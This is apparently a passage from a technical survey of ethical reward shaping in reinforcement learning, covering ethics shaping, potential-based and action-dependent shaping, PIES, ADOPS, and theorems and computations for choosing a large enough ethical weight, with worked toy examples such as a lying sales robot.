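In the experiments C is 0.95, so the number in brackets is 19. Suppose a state has four possible moves and the records contain one person, who moved right. Then Δ is 0.75 for moving right and −0.25 for each of the others, which makes moving right 19 times as probable as each alternative. The estimated probabilities are 0.86 for moving right and 0.045 for each other move.

The formula depends on the difference between counts, not their proportions. If 51 people took one action and 49 took the only other one, the formula makes the first 19², or 361, times as probable as the second, giving it an estimated probability of 99.7%. The method can therefore indicate near-unanimity when people are almost evenly divided about what to do.

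The method then compares h with the agent's own probabilities, p. It computes p from the agent's Q-values so that better-looking actions are more probable. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree:

D = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / h(a) )

The ethical reward for taking action a depends on D and on two thresholds, one close to 0 and one high:

- If h(a) is below the low threshold and the agent favours the action more than people do, the reward is −c₁D.
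- If h(a) is above the high threshold and the agent favours the action less than people do, the reward is +c₂D.
- Otherwise the reward is zero.

The penalty applies to actions people almost never take, such as hurting somebody, and the bonus applies to actions they almost always take, such as stopping for an injured person. The designer chooses c₁ and c₂. In a state with no records, all four moves have an estimated probability of 0.25, which is too high for the penalty and too low for the bonus. The agent therefore gets no ethical guidance in emergencies too rare to appear in the data.

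### Three experiments

Wu and Lin tested the method with SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that updates each value estimate using the next action the agent actually takes. They generated all the "human" data by computer, from random movements that followed ethical rules.

| Task | Individual reward | Rule in the "human" data | Effect of ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | 20 for reaching the milk, −1 for any other step | avoid quiet babies, comfort crying ones | fewer quiet babies hurt, more crying babies comforted |
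| Driving and Avoiding | −20 for a collision, 0.5 for driving straight | avoid injured cats first, then cars | significantly fewer cats hit, no significant change in collisions or total reward |
| Driving and Rescuing | as above | pick up elderly people stranded in traffic | significantly more people rescued, slightly lower total reward |

In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and entering a quiet baby's square hurts it. The simulated people followed each rule, to comfort crying babies and to avoid quiet ones, with probability 0.95. The shortest route takes 18 steps, and all 48,620 such routes earn the same individual reward. The robot can therefore behave somewhat more ethically without losing individual reward, by choosing a kinder route of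 the same length. The trained robot comforted more babies than the simulated people did because it planned its route, while they only reacted to babies next to them.

In the two driving tasks, the car moves faster than the other traffic and takes account only of the nearest obstacles in its own lane and the adjacent lanes. Some collisions are unavoidable, and the car sometimes has to choose between hitting a cat and hitting another car. Rescuing is harder than avoiding because the car has to drive to the exact position of a stranded person, whereas there may be several ways round a cat. Wu and Lin attribute the slightly lower reward in the rescue task to the extra lane changes, each of which forfeits the 0.5 reward for driving straight.

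The results are averages over 150 runs (1,000 for the counts of babies) with the best settings found for the learning rate, the discount factor, c₁ and c₂. They show that an agent can learn ethical rules present in its data. Because the researchers put those rules there, the experiments do not test the assumption that ordinary human behaviour contains the right rules.

### What the method guarantees

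The ethical reward depends on the agent's current probabilities, so the same action in the same state can earn a penalty early in training and nothing later. The combined problem is therefore not an ordinary MDP. Wu and Lin suggest discarding old records so that the agent can follow changing norms, which would also make the reward change over time. The usual convergence theorems do not cover either case, although in Grab a Milk, SARSA converged about as quickly with ethics shaping as without it.

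Nothing protects the individual optimum either, and the lower reward in Driving and Rescuing suggests that the agent gave some of it up.

Nor does the method guarantee ethical behaviour, which depends on the relative size of the two rewards. Suppose that crossing a quiet baby's square saves the robot two steps, worth 2, that people do it 5% of the time, and that there is a penalty but no bonus. When the robot is indifferent between crossing and going round, p is ½ for each, and

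D = ½ ln(0.5/0.05) + ½ ln(0.5/0.95) ≈ 0.83

The penalty outweighs the saving only if c₁ is above 2/0.83, or about 2.4. With a smaller c₁, the trained robot crosses the baby's square. If the designer later doubles the per-step penalty, the required c₁ doubles too. Wu and Lin give no rule for choosing these numbers, though later work computes ethical weights with a guarantee.

If the bonus is large, the robot could comfort a baby, step away and return for another bonus, like the robot that endangered and rescued the same person. This is possible because the state in Grab a Milk contains only the robot's position, not whether it has already comforted a baby. Wu and Lin's bonus falls to zero once the robot is as likely as people to make the move, which limits the problem but does not rule it out.

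### Why a penalty for lying is not a potential

Ethical rules are often about actions, such as lying, stealing or breaking a promise. A potential-based reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), depends only on the states before and after the action, so it gives the same reward to any two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state. Most rewards for particular actions do not meet this condition, so they are not potential-based.

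Suppose a customer asks a sales robot whether a second-hand phone has ever been repaired. Lying earns a reward of 1, telling the truth earns 0.6, and the conversation ends either way. A penalty of 1 for lying makes telling the truth optimal, but it applies to only one of two actions that lead to the same next state, so it cannot be potential-based shaping over states.

The designer could make the state record the lie by adding a state called Lied before the end of the conversation. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −1 in Lied, entering that state subtracts 0.9 from the reward. Leaving it adds 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the penalty is cancelled. The term now passes the test but no longer discourages lying.

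In Grab a Milk, different moves usually lead to different squares, so the reward for a single move rarely rules out a potential, but the rewards for a pair of moves can. Going right and then down ends in the same square as going down and then right, so a potential must give both routes the same discounted total. A penalty for a baby on only one route breaks this rule.

A term that fails the test can still leave the optimal policy unchanged, as the bonus of 0.5 per rescue did. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterising every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given task.

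### Potentials that depend on the action

Researchers have tried several times to extend the guarantee to rewards for actions. They wanted to speed up learning with advice from an expert, who may find it easier to recommend actions than to assign values to states.

In 2003, Wiewiora and two colleagues let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

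where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. The shaped value of each action is therefore its true value minus its potential. To recover the optimal policy, the agent has to add the potential back whenever it chooses an action.

For the sales robot, a potential of 1 for lying and 0 for telling the truth produces exactly the penalty the designer wanted. The shaped values are 1 − 1 = 0 for the lie and 0.6 for the truth. A robot that picks the higher shaped value tells the truth, so the optimum has changed. Adding the potentials back restores the optimality guarantee but also removes the penalty, so the robot compares 1 with 0.6 and lies.

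### Turning any reward into a moving potential

Even with action-dependent potentials, the shaping reward can cancel out an expert's advice. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives an example without discounting. An expert recommends the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent then takes it again, the shaping reward for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0.

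They therefore wanted a method that would accept any reward as advice and convert it into a potential automatically. A potential may change during training without losing the guarantee, as Bahrpeyma explains, provided that each step subtracts the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and adds the one in force when it arrives in the next. For potentials on states, the total is then minus the starting potential, whatever the agent does. (Algorithms that store old experience can break this rule by combining an old departure value with a newer arrival value.)

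In the 2015 method, the agent learns a second value function Φ alongside its ordinary Q-values. Φ estimates the future return from the negated advice, and the agent uses the latest estimates as an action-dependent potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that, once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals the advice on average. They also claimed that if Φ starts at zero, an agent that simply picks the action with the highest shaped value will be optimal for the original task.

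A shaping reward that equals the advice on average is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The agent in effect maximises the task reward plus the advice, so bad advice can change which policy is best.

The advice was good, so the experiments did not reveal the problem. In one experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, and the advice was to move the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. By the end of training, agents using the new method balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 steps, compared with 5,115 for agents with no advice and 9,511 for agents given the advice as an ordinary bonus.

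### The counterexample, step by step

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) identified the error in the proof. The shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to minus the potential Φ at time t, but the 2015 proof used the potential at time zero. Starting Φ at zero makes the correction unnecessary for the first action only, because Φ changes as soon as the agent starts to learn.

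One counterexample is a grid of four squares with γ = 0.3. The environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and no other reward. A bad expert gives the agent 1 for every move away from the goal.

Consider an agent in a square next to the goal. It can finish and earn 1, or it can move away, come back, and repeat this forever. The loop earns nothing from the task, but it earns the expert's reward on every second step:

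1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.10

This is more than 1, so adding the advice directly to the reward would make the loop optimal. The 2015 method is supposed to prevent that. Suppose the agent is already looping. Φ learns the advice with its sign reversed, so it settles at about −1.10 for moving away and 0.3 × −1.10 = −0.33 for coming back. The shaping reward for moving away is then

0.3 × (−0.33) − (−1.10) = 1

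The shaping reward for coming back is 0.3 × (−1.10) + 0.33 = 0, so the shaping rewards are exactly the expert's rewards. Finishing has a potential of 0 and still earns 1, which is less than the 1.10 from looping, so the agent keeps looping.

With the current potential added back, moving away is worth 1.10 − 1.10 = 0 and finishing is worth 1, so the agent correctly goes to the goal.

The experiments supported this analysis. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even when they explored more, while agents using the corrected method did. But with good advice, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that when the advice is always positive, the potentials become more negative as training goes on, so adding the latest potential subtracts more from a recommended action than the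 earlier shaping rewards had added.

The error made the 2015 version useful to a designer with an ethical aim. If the advice is a penalty of 1 for lying, that version makes the sales robot honest, but the robot lies again under the corrected version.

### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and Φ from the advice, again with its sign reversed. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

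Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/K after each episode until it reaches zero, where K is a number the designer chooses. From then on the agent follows the task reward alone, so the quality of the advice cannot affect the optimum.

In the four-square grid, PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, both on a larger grid and on the pole-balancing task. However, the researchers chose K according to the quality of the advice (5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one), which a designer cannot do without knowing how good the advice is.

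Suppose the sales robot has already learned its values, the advice is a penalty of 1 for lying, and K is 50. Lying is then worth 1 − ξ and telling the truth is worth 0.6. The robot is honest for 30 episodes, indifferent in the 31st, and lies in every episode from the 32nd. PIES can make an agent behave better while it is learning, which a potential may fail to do, but the improvement does not last into the final policy. The designer could keep the robot honest by stopping the fading at ξ = 0.5, but would then lose the optimality guarantee.

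*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The bonus was set to reach zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The guarantee concerns which policy is optimal for the task reward, but these agents failed to find or keep a good policy without the bonus.

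Another method in the same comparison, potential-based intrinsic motivation, adds the bonus to the reward during the episode and subtracts all of it on the last step. Because the subtraction has to make up for discounting, it can be around 10¹⁹ times the original bonus with γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. Agents trained with this method never scored a point. If the method were used with an ethical penalty, the agent would get the penalty back on the last step as a reward enlarged by the same factor.

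### Correcting the bonus only where it matters

The 2025 paper's own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), keeps the bonus throughout training. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would otherwise alter which actions are best for the task.

Let V(s) be the best individual return from a state, and Q(s, a) the individual return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Let W(s) be the highest return from the added reward F that a policy can earn while remaining optimal for the task. For each action, the method calculates

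G = V(s) − Q(s, a) + W(s) − γW(s′) − F

G is the extra reward that would make an action exactly as good as the best one when both rewards count. If the action is suboptimal for the task, the method adds G − ε, for some tiny ε, whenever G − ε is negative, which puts the action just below the best one. If the action is optimal for the task, the method adds G whenever G is positive, which makes the action equal to the best one again.

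ADOPS allows some added rewards that potential-based shaping cannot express. The paper's example is a bonus equal to the task reward. Adding it doubles every reward, which does not change the optimal policies, but the bonus lacks the potential form because its total depends on what the agent does. ADOPS leaves such a bonus unchanged.

The optimal values are rarely available, so the practical version uses neural network estimates of the current policy's values instead. By the theorem for this version, the corrected reward preserves the set of optimal policies, provided that training ends only in "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if, in some state, its action can be replaced by one that is at least as good under the current policy and strictly better under the policy that results from the change. The proof uses the true values of the current policy, so in practice the result also depends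 on how accurate the networks are.

Over 20 runs in Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES and the other methods with optimality guarantees. A variant that phases in the correction during training did best, and was the only one reported to beat the uncorrected exploration bonus significantly (p = 0.038).

Applied to the sales robot, ADOPS protects the lie. With a penalty of 1 for lying, the lie has a combined value of 1 − 1 = 0. The truth has a combined value of 0.6, but it is suboptimal for the task, and its G is

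1 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.6

ADOPS therefore subtracts 0.6 + ε from the reward for telling the truth. Telling the truth then has a value of −ε, so the robot lies.

The practical version needs the stability assumption here. If the robot's current policy is to tell the truth, the correction raises the combined value of lying to 0.6, the same as for telling the truth, so the robot has no strict reason to switch. If its current policy is to lie, telling the truth is strictly worse. The honest policy is therefore unstable, and the theorem assumes training will not end with that policy.

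Under ADOPS, an ethical term cannot break a tie between equally rewarded actions either. If lying and telling the truth both earned 1, ADOPS would add 1 to the reward for lying, which would cancel the penalty.

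## The Public Civility Game and the search for a large enough ethical weight

Any penalty above 0.4 for lying makes the sales robot tell the truth. A large enough penalty is harder to find in a bigger problem. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves that a large enough ethical weight exists in any finite MDP that meets one condition, and gives an algorithm for computing it.

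They design an ethical reward in two steps. The designer first turns moral knowledge into rewards, then combines these with the individual reward, a step they call ethical embedding. Their guarantee covers only the second step and takes the rewards from the first as given.

### Three ways to deal with garbage

In the Public Civility Game, two agents walk across a small grid to their own destinations. A piece of garbage blocks the left agent's way, and there is a bin nearby. The right agent follows a fixed routine, so only the left one learns. It receives three rewards:

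- The individual reward is 20 at the destination and −1 for any other step.
- The normative reward is −10 for throwing the garbage at the other agent and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluative reward is 10 for pushing the garbage into the bin and 0 otherwise.

Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors keep the normative reward, which consists only of punishments, separate from the evaluative reward, which consists only of praise, so that an agent can't make up for broken rules by collecting praise. They call a policy ethical if its normative and evaluative returns are both the highest attainable. An ethical-optimal policy is one with the highest individual return among the ethical policies.

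Both ethical rewards get the same weight w, so the agent learns from the individual reward plus w times the sum of the other two. Three policies are optimal for some value of w:

| Policy | Individual return | Normative return | Evaluative return | Optimal for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented: hit nobody, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
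| Ethical: put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

These returns fit a discount factor of 0.7 and policies that collect the destination reward on the fourth, fifth or sixth step. The unethical policy, for example, earns −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. The garbage reaches the bin on the fifth step, so the praise is worth 0.7⁴ × 10 = 2.4.

The combined returns are 4.67 − 10w, 2.27 and 0.59 + 2.4w. The first two are equal when

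w = (4.67 − 2.27)/10 = 0.24

and the last two are equal when

w = (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7

At a weight of 0.5, the agent spares its neighbour but does not use the bin. At weights above 0.7, it behaves as the designer wants but loses 4.08 of its 4.67 in individual return. The loss is large for a two-step detour because a discount factor of 0.7 shrinks later rewards quickly.

### Why a finite weight is enough

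The theorem assumes a finite MDP with at least one ethical policy. Under these assumptions, there is a finite ethical weight w for which every optimal policy of the combined problem is ethical-optimal.

The proof uses the fact that a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies. Let π be an ethical-optimal policy and ρ an unethical deterministic one. In some state, ρ has a lower ethical return than π, where the ethical return is the normative and evaluative returns added together. It may have a higher individual return there, but it stops being optimal once w exceeds

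(individual return of ρ − individual return of π) / (ethical return of π − ethical return of ρ)

The denominator is positive, so this ratio is finite, and since there are finitely many such ratios, the largest is finite too. When the ethical weight exceeds that maximum, no unethical deterministic policy is optimal. An ethical policy with a lower individual return than π has a lower combined return at every weight, because their ethical returns are equal. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so above the maximum it must be ethical-optimal. Optimal policies that randomise are also ethical-optimal, since they only mix actions that are themselves optimal.

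In the game, the ratio is 4.08/12.4 ≈ 0.33 for the unethical policy and 1.68/2.4 = 0.7 for the regimented one, so the weight must exceed 0.7. For any such weight, the combined problem is still an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning keeps its guarantee. The policy that maximizes the individual reward alone is no longer optimal, as the designer intended.

### Computing the weight

A problem with 100 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies, so nobody can check them one by one. The 2021 algorithm has three steps:

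1. Compute the part of the convex hull that belongs to weights of the form (1, w, w). An algorithm called convex hull value iteration does this. It works like value iteration but stores a set of return vectors in place of each single value, and it discards vectors that are not best for any weight.
2. Pick out the policies on this part of the hull with the highest ethical return in every state. These are the ethical-optimal ones.
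3. Find a w at which an ethical-optimal policy beats every other policy on the hull in every state. With n policies and |S| states, this means solving n × |S| linear inequalities in one unknown.

The first step accounts for nearly all the computation and takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration. According to the algorithm, any ethical weight above 0.7 is large enough for the game, and the researchers used 0.71. A Q-learning agent trained with that weight learned to take the garbage to the bin.

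The first step requires the transition probabilities. A designer who has them could skip computing the weight, because the second step already produces the ethical-optimal policy. The weight is useful when the designer controls the rewards and the agent has to learn the policy.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* adds that the guarantee applies once the agent has learned a good enough approximation of the optimal policy. In the game, this condition is demanding at a weight of 0.71, where the ethical policy has a combined return of 2.29 and the regimented one 2.27. An agent within about 1% of the optimum may still ignore the bin. At a weight of 2, the returns are 5.39 and 2.27, so the agent has much more room for error.

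### When no policy is best on both counts

The theorem's condition that ethical behaviour be possible is stronger than it sounds, because it requires a single policy to be best on both the norms and the praise.

The rescue robot from earlier can break this condition. Suppose each rescue has an evaluative reward of 1 and we start with no normative penalties. Every policy then satisfies the norms equally well, and the endless loop of rescuing and endangering the same person has the highest evaluative return, 5.26. The loop is therefore the ethical-optimal policy by definition, and the theorem guarantees it for every weight above 0.84. The embedding works correctly here, and the fault is in the rewards the designer chose. Vishwanath and colleagues recommend that researchers now concentrate on this earlier step of representing ethics in objectives and constraints.

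The obvious fix is to add a normative penalty, such as 0.5, each time the robot endangers the person. The best normative return is then 0, which the robot gets by leaving or by rescuing the person once and finishing its job. The best evaluative return is still 5.26, which only the loop achieves. No policy achieves both returns, so no ethical policy exists and the theorem does not apply.

From Danger, the combined returns are 4.2 for leaving, 3.6 + w for rescuing and finishing, and about 2.9w for the loop. Rescuing and finishing is optimal while w is between 0.6 and 1.9. Above that the loop is optimal, so a designer who raised the weight past 1.9 to be safe would bring the loop back.

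A small risk of harm can also make the condition fail. If pushing the garbage to the bin carried a 1% chance of hitting the other agent, the regimented policy would follow the norm best, but the ethical policy would earn the most praise, so neither would be best on both.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) simplifies the scheme to one ethical reward. This avoids conflict between separate ethical components, but the designer has to settle any conflict between norms and praise when choosing the numbers for that reward.

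### Ranked values

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) dropped the condition by asking the designer to rank the values. Each value has its own reward, and the agent's own task counts as one of the values, "achievement", which may not come first. An ethical policy is one that is best in lexicographic order, meaning that a lower-ranked value matters only between policies that tie on all the higher-ranked ones. Such a policy always exists in a finite MDP, even when the values conflict.

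They proved that for any ranking there are positive weights whose optimal policies are all ethical in this sense. The proof constructs the weights from the bottom of the ranking up. With two values, the largest ratio from the earlier proof gives a weight at which the higher value always takes priority. The weighted sum of the two is then treated as a single reward, and the step is repeated to add the next value up.

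A designer who ranks the norm above praise, and praise above the job, wants the rescue robot to perform one rescue and then do the job. Weights of 1 on all three rewards produce this behavior. Raising only the norm's weight doesn't change it, because only the loop incurs the penalty for violating the norm. If the designer ranks praise above the norm, the loop is best again.

The new algorithm computes the convex hull, sorts its policies by the ranking, and uses linear programming to find the smallest suitable weights. The researchers tested it on a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. They ranked safety first, comfort second and achievement last. The policy that maximizes achievement alone has an achievement return of 10, with penalties for both pedestrians and bumps. A Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy, which has an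 achievement return of 6 and no penalties.

The weights for the car are 1, 0.75 and 0.55. If they follow the order in which the paper lists the rewards (achievement, comfort, safety), safety has the lowest weight even though the designer ranks it first. The ethical policy still comes first because it avoids every bump and every pedestrian, so the order of comfort and safety doesn't affect it. But a car that could avoid only one of them would lose more reward for hitting a bump (7.5) than a pedestrian (5.5). The weights therefore make the ethical policy optimal in this environment but don't rank the other policies as the designer would.

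Computing time grows quickly with the number of values. The researchers measured it on artificial grids with one dimension per value. For grids seven squares long in each dimension, the averages were:

| Values | States | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra value multiplies the number of states by seven and the computation time by between eight and 25. Thirteen of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of values took more than ten hours. Computing the convex hull takes almost all of this time, so a designer who changes the ranking can keep the hull and recompute the rest in a fraction of a second. The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), reports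 that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the ranking.

### How the weight depends on the environment

The weight of 0.7 is specific to one grid, one discount factor and one set of rewards. The next table shows the effect of changing each of these separately. In the column without a bin, only the unethical and regimented policies remain, so the regimented policy is ethical-optimal.

| Version of the game | Weight needed without a bin | Weight needed with a bin |
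|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Destination reward of 21 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Thrown garbage hits the other agent once in 1,000 throws | 240 | 1.69 |
| Thrown garbage hits ten steps later | 8.5 | 1.52 |

The fourth row has the largest change. If a throw does harm with probability 0.001, its expected normative return is −0.01 instead of −10. The agent still gains 2.4 by throwing, so the lower threshold rises from 0.24 to 2.4/0.01 = 240. As the probability approaches zero, the required weight grows without limit, because under the definition of an ethical policy, no individual gain justifies even a tiny avoidable risk. With the bin, a weight of 1.69 is enough, because the reward for using it draws the agent away from throwing.

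A delay weakens a penalty just as a low probability does. In the last row the episode continues until the garbage lands, and discounting shrinks the penalty of 10 to 0.28. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Safe Value Functions*, for deterministic systems where certain failures must never happen. They proved that a finite penalty is enough if there is an upper limit T on the time between the mistake that makes failure unavoidable and the failure itself. Their sufficient penalty grows roughly like 1/γᵀ, which can be enormous for an agent that discounts heavily. Often nobody can compute the smallest penalty that works.

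A designer can sometimes settle for a cruder number that needs less information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers deterministic problems in which an unsafe state traps the agent and costs it C at every later step. Suppose individual rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and every unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. The agent can then collect at most r_max for H steps before paying C forever, while staying safe earns at least r_min forever. Safe actions are always better if

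C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a limit of H = 10 steps requires a penalty of 1.87, and a limit of 50 steps requires 193. The designer still has to know H but does not need the convex hull.

Randomness can also affect how large a weight is needed. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty on unsafe final states that would make the agent as safe as possible whatever its task. Their formula multiplies the range of the individual rewards by D/C, where D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode and C is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. With rewards between −1 and 0, D = 2 and C = 1, the penalty is 2. If chance plays a bigger part and C falls to 0.2, the penalty rises to 10. A smaller penalty sometimes worked in their example, so the formula is best read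 as a safe upper estimate.

D and C are hard to estimate without knowing the environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent set the penalty during training, using the gap between its lowest and highest value estimates so far. This works without a model, but the estimate leaves out C. The method also covers only unsafe states that end the episode.

### Continuous actions

The proof takes the largest of a finite set of ratios. If the agent can choose any amount of harm on a continuous scale, there may be no largest ratio.

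Suppose an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1. The task pays √a, and the ethical cost is a, so the ethical policy is a = 0. Under a weight w the agent maximises

√a − wa

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(2√a) = w, so for any w of at least ½ the optimum is

a = 1/(4w²)

This is 0.25 for a weight of 1 and 0.0025 for a weight of 10. It is never zero, so no finite weight makes the ethical policy optimal. The ratio of individual gain to ethical loss in the proof is √a/a = 1/√a, which grows without limit as a approaches zero, so under any finite weight a small enough harm gains the agent more reward than the ethical term subtracts.

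The failure comes from the shapes of the reward and penalty functions. If the task reward were 3a, any weight above 3 would work. Changing the penalty to √a instead would make zero optimal for any weight above 1, but the penalty would no longer be proportional to the harm. *CSPO* (2026) summarises a similar result from the optimisation literature. Smooth penalties such as squares typically solve a constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and a finite coefficient is enough only for certain penalties with a kink, under further conditions.

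If the actions are rounded, the theorem holds again, but the required weight depends on the size of the rounding step. When the smallest positive action is 0.0001, any weight above 1/√0.0001 = 100 makes zero optimal. If the step is a hundred times finer, the weight has to exceed 1,000. A designer who can tolerate a little harm can use a smaller weight, since a weight of 5 keeps a down to 0.01.

Randomised policies cause a related difficulty even with finitely many actions. Many modern algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, so the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, proved that no finite penalty recovers the constrained optimum exactly in this setting, although a large enough one gets as close as the designer wants. Above some finite penalty, an agent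 that always takes the most probable action is safe. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, the number that multiplies the entropy bonus.

At an ethical weight of 0.71, the margin in the civility game is so small that an agent choosing once between the ethical and regimented policies, with a temperature of 0.1, would pick the ethical one only 56% of the time. At a weight of 2, it would almost always pick the ethical policy.

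### What large weights do to learning

When the theorem's condition holds, every weight above the threshold gives the same optimal policies. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved the same for their failure penalties. A designer who doesn't know the threshold might therefore set the weight to a million and assume that is large enough.

The agent has to learn from this reward, which is hard when harm is rare. In the version of the game without a bin, suppose a throw does harm once in 1,000 times. At the threshold weight of 240, each hit carries a penalty of 2,400, while a throw gains the agent 2.4. The agent receives no penalty until the first hit, which takes 1,000 throws on average. After that, its estimate of the average penalty per throw is still very noisy. Bringing the standard error down to 1 takes about 5,750 throws, five or six of which hit someone.

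*CSPO* warns that, in practice, large coefficients make the updates of deep reinforcement learning noisier and can leave the agent overly cautious. Massiani, Heim and colleagues mention poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off in a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They varied the penalty for entering the lava from 0 to 5. The agent learned unsafe policies with small penalties and took longer to converge with large ones.

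Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) ran a more demanding comparison in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained soft actor-critic (a neural-network method with an entropy bonus) with a small penalty and with a large one. In one task, a simulated wheeled robot had to follow a winding path without leaving its lane. In the other, a drone had to fly a loop under a low ceiling. Both reference paths crossed the safety limit, so a safe robot could not follow them exactly. The results come from ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run. The last row for each task shows their own method, which only allows actions from which a learned backup policy can still reach safety.

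| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Typical tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Small penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Lane | Large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Lane | Backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Drone | Small penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone | Large penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Drone | Backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

The large penalty made the agent almost completely safe, but in the lane task it also doubled the tracking error. The third row shows that much of this extra error was avoidable, because there was a better safe policy that the agent had not found. The backup method also has a drawback, since its guarantee requires an accurate, deterministic model of the robot.

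Still, large penalties did better than some more sophisticated methods. In the lane task, two algorithms designed to handle constraints kept only 30.0% and 64.2% of episodes safe. A large penalty may be the best option for a designer without a model of the environment, even though it gives up some of the individual return that an ethical-optimal policy would keep.

The size of the ethical reward matters as much as the weight, because only their product enters the combined reward. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a smaller penalty for falling into a hole required a larger coefficient to produce similar behaviour. Comparing weights across papers is therefore of little use without also comparing the rewards they multiply.

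### Criticism since 2025

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that trying many weights can only find policies on the convex hull, so it misses some compromises between ethics and the task. This does not affect the embedding theorem, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues showed in 2023 that every policy that is best under a ranking lies on the hull. They acknowledged that weighted sums have limitations but defended them because the Bellman equation still holds for the combined reward, so ordinary algorithms can learn from it.

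The criticism by Ghasemi and Crowley is harder to answer. They argue that a combined reward hides trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the gap between the reward and what the designer meant. They want researchers to test whether ethical behaviour lasts when incentives change. They do not discuss the embedding theorem, but the smallest sufficient weight would do badly on such a test. With a weight of 0.71, the agent would ignore the bin if the destination reward rose from 20 to 21, because the threshold would rise to 0.73. The designer would have to notice the change and compute a new weight. With a weight of 2, the agent would keep using the bin until the destination reward passed 63.

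## Harm that no benefit can offset and the limits of a single number

With a finite ethical weight, a large enough individual reward can always outweigh a harm. For some harms, a designer may want to rule this out, so that no bonus for a fast delivery, however large, could justify extra risk to somebody's life.

Shakerinava and colleagues formalize the idea that no benefit can offset certain harms as an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. Representing such a preference takes a pair of numbers instead of a single one.

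### The axiom that fails

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, starts from preferences between gambles. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences amount to maximising the average of a single number, called utility, exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
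- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

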